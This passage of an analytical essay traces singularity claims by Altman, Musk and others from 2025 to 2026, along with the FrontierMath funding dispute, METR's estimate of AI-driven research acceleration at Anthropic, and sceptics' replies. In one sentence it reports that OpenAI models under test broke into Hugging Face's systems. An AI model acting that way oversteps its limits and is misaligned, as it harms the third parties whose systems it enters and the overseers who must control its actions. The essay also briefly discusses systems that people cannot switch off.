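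The same writer considered whether OpenAI might be running these accounts so that investors would believe the leaks while rivals dismissed them. That could work only once, because rivals would believe later leaks if the first ones came true, and investors would stop believing them if the first ones didn't.

By the night of 19 January the rumours had become specific. Marcus quotes an influencer who claimed that Altman had "just called an emergency meeting" and that AGI was "weeks not years" away.

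### The Axios report and the new administration

The rumours also reached a mainstream outlet that day, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that within weeks a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" able to do complex human tasks. As an example, Axios imagined a user asking for new payment software and the agent designing, testing and delivering it. Unnamed sources in government and at AI companies told Axios that progress had exceeded projections, and that several OpenAI staff were "both jazzed and spooked". Altman had arranged to brief US officials behind closed doors in Washington on 30 January.

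Axios also cautioned that the AI world is "full of hype", that investors gain from presenting small advances as epic ones, and that most people struggled to get existing models to do anything like human work. It warned that invented facts would be a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots.

Meyer (2025) called the article "rather breathless" in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*. He asked OpenAI whether it was the company in question and got no reply. Mowshowitz did not accept the briefing as evidence of a secret advance. He thought officials ought to be briefed anyway, because the administration and Congress were new and o3 was nearly ready for release.

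The products that followed were much more modest than super-agents. Meyer cited a report that OpenAI would launch Operator, an agent that carries out tasks for a user, as soon as that month. By the end of January, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #101*, people were trying it, and Altman was promising to extend it to cheaper subscriptions. OpenAI was also preparing o3-mini, which Altman described as faster but worse at most things than o1-pro, the company's strongest model on sale. The full o3 came out in April.

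The dates suggest a political motive. Altman was in Washington for Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January, and had personally given $1 million to the inaugural fund. OpenAI had just published an "Economic Blueprint" promising that AI could help reindustrialise the country, and Axios expected Congress to consider a large bill on AI infrastructure. Stargate, a plan for a claimed $500 billion of private investment in American AI infrastructure, was announced the same week. Talk of imminent superintelligence would have helped OpenAI argue that these plans were urgent.

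That may explain why sources spoke to Axios when they did, but it explains the staff posts poorly. A company hoping for light regulation would be unlikely to want one of its safety researchers to say publicly that nobody knew how to control its future product. Altman also used inauguration day to tell everyone to lower their expectations.

### Brown's post and Altman's denial

Noam Brown was the first to object in public. He had built AI systems that beat strong poker players, and his work on giving a program more time to compute an answer had led to o1. On Friday 17 January he complained of "vague AI hype on social media". He saw good reasons to be optimistic about further progress, but wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain" and that OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence.

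The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) took this as a direct challenge to McAleer. Strictly, both men could be right, because McAleer had claimed only that OpenAI knew how to create superintelligence. But if plenty of research problems remained, OpenAI was closer to having a promising direction than to knowing how to do it.

On Monday 20 January, Altman wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again". He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. The company had "some very cool stuff" coming, he said, but he asked people to "chill" and cut their expectations "100x".

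Marcus wrote that day that Altman had "walked it back", referring to the essay's claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Altman's words do not support this reading, because a company can know how to build something it has not yet built. Altman was denying the previous week's rumour. Brown's remark is harder to reconcile with the essay, although he may have meant the problems between AGI and superintelligence.

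Altman had already been lowering expectations for o3. Earlier in January he joked that people would at first find it smarter than themselves, ask about dinner ten minutes later, and ten minutes after that complain that it was bad and slow. Mowshowitz took the joke as evidence that o3 was not much better than outsiders supposed.

The denial annoyed some of the people who had been most excited. One of them, who posts as Chubby, called it "a blatant insult" to suggest that the community had created the hype. Chubby reminded Altman of the cryptic strawberry photos he had posted before o1, his six-word story and his employees' talk of an "enslaved god". McAleer had written that an "enslaved god is the only good future". Mollick found it "really weird" that a lab building something it considered dangerous reported its progress mainly through "vague and oracular X posts".

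Chubby's complaint is fair when applied to Altman's own posts. Altman was not responsible for the anonymous accounts, but his hints had led people to look for hidden meanings, which made the accounts easier to believe.

Nolan mistakenly attributes to Altman's January essay, "Reflections", the estimate that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", which does not appear there. Chubby knew that the phrase came from "The Intelligence Age", which Altman had published in September 2024.

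### The dispute over FrontierMath

Outsiders could not use o3, so the evidence for a breakthrough was largely its test scores. In the same week, its score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI, came into question. OpenAI had announced in December that o3 solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%.

Epoch had introduced the benchmark on 8 November without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Its contract barred it from revealing this until around the launch of o3, and it disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced the model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. In January a contractor complained about this in a forum post, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised.

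Besiroglu said that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. He also mentioned a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which Epoch could use to check results independently. In a fuller statement to Mowshowitz, Epoch explained that this set was not ready. OpenAI owned all 300 problems and had received about 200 of them in early December. Epoch was to hold back the solutions to 50 of the other 100, but it had not yet chosen which 50, so nobody could have used them to check the December score.

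Marcus told Fortune that the public presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". Others pointed out that a company that promised not to train on the problems could still inflate its result by running each version of a model on the test and keeping whichever scored best.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI answered both concerns. He said that the company had not trained on any data derived from FrontierMath or aimed at it, had downloaded the problems long after fixing its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. Mowshowitz considered this definitive for o3, though he noted that OpenAI might act differently with o3's successor. The denial was specific and McAleese was in a position to know, but outsiders could not check it. Mowshowitz heard that many mathematicians still felt OpenAI had cheated.

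The much higher scores of 2026 show that AI could solve problems of this kind without any trick, but not how well o3 would have done in December 2024 on problems OpenAI had never had access to.

### Steven Adler on the race to AGI

On 27 January, Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced on X that he had left OpenAI late the previous year after four years there. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as calling the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely it was that anyone would solve it in time. He was not replying to his former colleagues' posts, and because he had left before they wrote them, he was in no position to confirm or deny a January breakthrough.

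Adler argued that even a laboratory that wants to develop AGI carefully is under pressure to hurry, because a rival that is behind can catch up by cutting corners. If the careful laboratory speeds up to keep its lead, it puts the same pressure on everyone else. Adler called this "a really bad equilibrium", meaning a situation that no company can improve by changing course alone. He hoped that the laboratories would be candid about the safety regulations needed to stop it.

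The argument also bears on a question from Davos that month, when Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, asked Amodei why he kept working on AI if he really thought its risks were about as large as its benefits. Mowshowitz gave the likely answer, that others would build it anyway, and less carefully. Many people at competing companies can believe this at once, which gives each of them a reason to keep going.

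Adler later joined eleven other former employees in a court brief arguing that OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control of the company, as The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* recounts. On the day of his thread, American technology investors were alarmed by DeepSeek's cheap, capable model. Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

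## Musk's "event horizon" post and later claims that the singularity has begun

Elon Musk posted "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" on X in late February 2025, about a month after Altman had told his followers to chill. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’* says he posted it on a Sunday soon after the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February. Prophecy Update's *AI Singularity Explained And What It Means* (2025), a blog entry from Friday 28 February, says Musk sounded the alarm "on Monday". Neither outlet gives a calendar date. Sunday 23 February is an inference that fits both accounts, because part of that Sunday in the United States was already Monday in Europe and Asia. Musk's company xAI had released its flagship model, Grok 3, less than a week before. Slashdot readers were already commenting on *xAI Releases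 Its Latest Flagship Model, Grok 3* (2025) on 18 February.

### What the image claims

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing, not even light, can escape. The singularity lies further in, so someone on the horizon has not reached it but can no longer avoid it. Taken literally, Musk's post meant that the singularity had not yet happened but that nobody could now prevent it.

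In 2026, Bostrom used black holes to explain how people might miss the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as saying that someone would "glide over the hole's event horizon" while "everything still seems the same as before". This is possible if the black hole is large. The danger to a falling body is the difference in gravity between its head and its feet, which at the horizon shrinks with the square of the black hole's mass. The difference is about twenty million times Earth's surface gravity for a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun, but only about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity for the one at the centre of the Milky Way, which is as heavy as four million Suns.

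Physicists define an event horizon by whether light will ever escape, so nobody can locate it exactly without knowing the future. The image fits Altman's remark that nobody can know when the critical moment happens, but it is an odd choice for Musk, who was saying the moment had arrived.

The comparison is weakest on the point of no return. Physics rules out a return from a black hole, but no law of nature stops a company from cancelling a training run. AI could reach a point of no return only for some other reason, such as competition so fierce that no company will stop first, or a system that people cannot switch off. Musk mentions neither in his nine-word post.

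### Warning or advertisement

The Washington Examiner took the post as a warning. It cited a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson in which Musk said that AI had the potential for "civilizational destruction" and asked for government oversight. It also contrasted the post with Vance's complaint in Paris that people at such conferences are often "too risk-averse". The broadcaster Glenn Beck was more alarmed. In Blaze Media's *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained*, he places the event horizon "right at the lip" of the black hole, just before a ship's crew shout to turn around and find that they can't.

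Both readings rely on things Musk had said earlier, since in the post he neither calls the singularity bad nor asks anyone to do anything. Neither outlet mentions that Musk owned a company competing to build the technology. On 13 February he had told a conference in Dubai that Grok 3 was at times "scary smart", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025), and that it outperformed everything released so far. That phrase is both a warning and a sales pitch, and his post ten days later can be read either way.

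Musk may well have meant both. Someone who believes that superintelligence is dangerous but inevitable has a reason to want his own company to build it first. Steven Adler had described this race in January. Believing that superintelligence is inevitable is also convenient for the owner of such a company, because he can hardly be blamed for hastening something that would happen anyway.

### Musk's forecasts

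In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He added that it would be smarter than every human on Earth within five years. He had previously expected full AGI in 2029, and he said progress might speed up because the chip shortage was easing.

Morris pointed out that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially when he has a related product to sell. Musk had said for years that self-driving Teslas were imminent, and he had once expected SpaceX to fly to Mars by 2024. The Cybertruck arrived more than two years late. When Musk made the AI forecast, he was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI.

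By June 2025, Musk was slightly less specific about the date. Founderboat's *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (2025), a summary of his talk at a Y Combinator event on 17 June, reports that he said digital superintelligence could arrive "as soon as 2025 or 2026" and that an intelligence explosion was in its "extremely early stages".

The forecast that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025 failed on any ordinary reading. The phrase has no agreed test, but an AI that fitted it should have been able to do a competent office worker's job, and companies had not got agents to do that by the end of the year. The five-year forecast runs to 2029 and is still open.

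### From "The Gentle Singularity" to "Welcome to the Singularity"

Altman took up Musk's image in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", writing that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) explains this horizon as the point when AI begins to improve itself, and reports a heated debate on social media. Altman's evidence was modest. Scientists had told OpenAI that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He also expected AI to start producing novel insights in 2026, and that year's mathematical results have proved him right.

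Altman described a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. This is closer to Kurzweil's period of rapid change than to Vinge's sudden break. It fits with an event horizon only if nobody notices crossing it, in which case normal daily life is not evidence against the claim that the crossing has happened.

Musk went further in January 2026, a week after the deadline he had set for AI smarter than any human. According to LaPresse (2026), he said on Peter Diamandis's podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". As evidence, he cited AI's exponential growth through better algorithms, chips and data. xAI had just closed a $20 billion funding round. He used "singularity" to mean both accelerating progress and machines surpassing people, and he expected both to bring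 an age of abundance.

A month later, Musk cited a very different kind of evidence, a website where AI agents exchange posts. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reports that he saw the beginning of the singularity in it. Agents talking to one another is new, but it does not show that they are smarter than people or improving themselves.

In July both Altman and Musk said the singularity had begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman contrasted this with lunch-table conversations a decade earlier, when he and his colleagues did not expect to see superintelligence themselves. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances, including an incident that month in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company,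 Hugging Face. He also argued that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. That is true, but calculators and chess programs were superhuman at some things long before anyone said the singularity had begun.

By late November 2026 Musk was using "singularity" for almost any large improvement. On 22 November he wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mark, 2026, *Elon Musk*). According to a forum post, he used the same welcome that day for a new version of the driving software his company Tesla sells, which he said was 25 times safer (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*).

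A better case came from mathematics that month, when an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and two laboratories released rival proofs, five hours apart, of a conjecture in complexity theory that had been open for 47 years. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026), written within days of these results, cites both but calls the first only a "claimed proof". Both are much stronger evidence of superhuman ability than anything Musk or Altman could have cited in 2025, though only in mathematics.

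### The sceptics' replies

Most of the replies date from the summer of 2026, before those proofs. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word, so he tried several definitions himself. Kurzweil's version requires people to merge with computers, which has not happened. Good's argument, as Marcus reads it, is about AI that is better than the best humans at everything, which does not exist. Marcus judged that AI could do at most two of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. He also cited reports that employers who had boasted of cutting staff were hiring again. The autumn's results may have raised his count, but they don't affect the tasks involving films, novels and biographies.

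Marcus's argument about control is less convincing. He writes that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't. But if greed and rivalry reliably keep every company from stopping, the result is much the same in practice as if nobody could. Marcus has shown that turning back is physically possible, but whether anyone does depends on companies and governments.

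In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney focus on self-improvement. They point out that a model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing from what it does afterwards. A better model requires a new training run, with fresh data and a great many chips. This is accurate, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better successor, and a model with fixed parameters could do that. Their stronger objection is that people still start and direct every such improvement. Axios likewise reported that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

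Riemer and Peter also deny that humans and machines are climbing a "single ladder" of intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Anil Seth similarly told Live Science that a singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". This unevenness counts heavily against Musk's claim to have seen "unequivocal" superintelligence. It counts less against a runaway loop, since an AI that excelled at AI research could still start one even if it was bad at other tasks.

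Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk was "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". But he accepted that AI was slowly approaching the point where most improvements to it come from AI. He compared this to how people have used tools to make better tools, from flint to compilers. The comparison is fair while people do most of the thinking, but it gets weaker as they do less.

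Demis Hassabis said, more cautiously, at a Google conference in May 2026 that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Someone in the foothills has most of the climb ahead and can still turn back, unlike someone on an event horizon. Marcus called this wording "safer". It is also harder to disprove, because Hassabis did not say how far the foothills extend.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

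The runaway loop is the easiest of the usual meanings of "singularity" to test, because it implies that AI research should keep speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

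The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. When METR included models from all developers, the benchmark figure dropped to 1.4, so it is unclear how far the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic.

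Self-improvement requires AI to be the cause of the speed-up, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

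Another limit, Lorica notes, is that much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging messier work. The Associated Press left this out when it reported, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Musk's post and "The Gentle Singularity" both appeared during the earlier period that METR used as its baseline. Acceleration has been measured at only one company, and it came months after Altman wrote that the takeoff had started.

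### From faster research to a runaway loop

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the finding is more important than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if overall progress has doubled.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit a year. For the total to rise from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra's own estimate is that algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast.
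2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She puts it at perhaps ten times today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times, close to her figure, but they can only guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Her result also depends heavily on the second step. If labour counted for 70% of the total instead of half, tripling algorithmic progress would take about five times the labour, not nine.

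Even a boost of that size would not by itself be a runaway. A lab that permanently works at double speed makes ten years of progress every five years. In a runaway loop, each further ten years' worth of progress would take less time than the last. We cannot tell from one year of faster progress whether it is a single jump in speed or the start of a continuing acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages to see which the evidence supports. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold research back however much labour AI supplies. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against some economists'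 expectation that this shortage would slow research immediately, but it could still do so later. He is only slightly more confident than before in the third stage, that extra effort leads to a more capable model.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence on Davidson's main uncertainty. Davidson thinks a self-sustaining explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he expects AI progress to become two to three times faster if AI fully takes over AI research, and he doubts society could cope.
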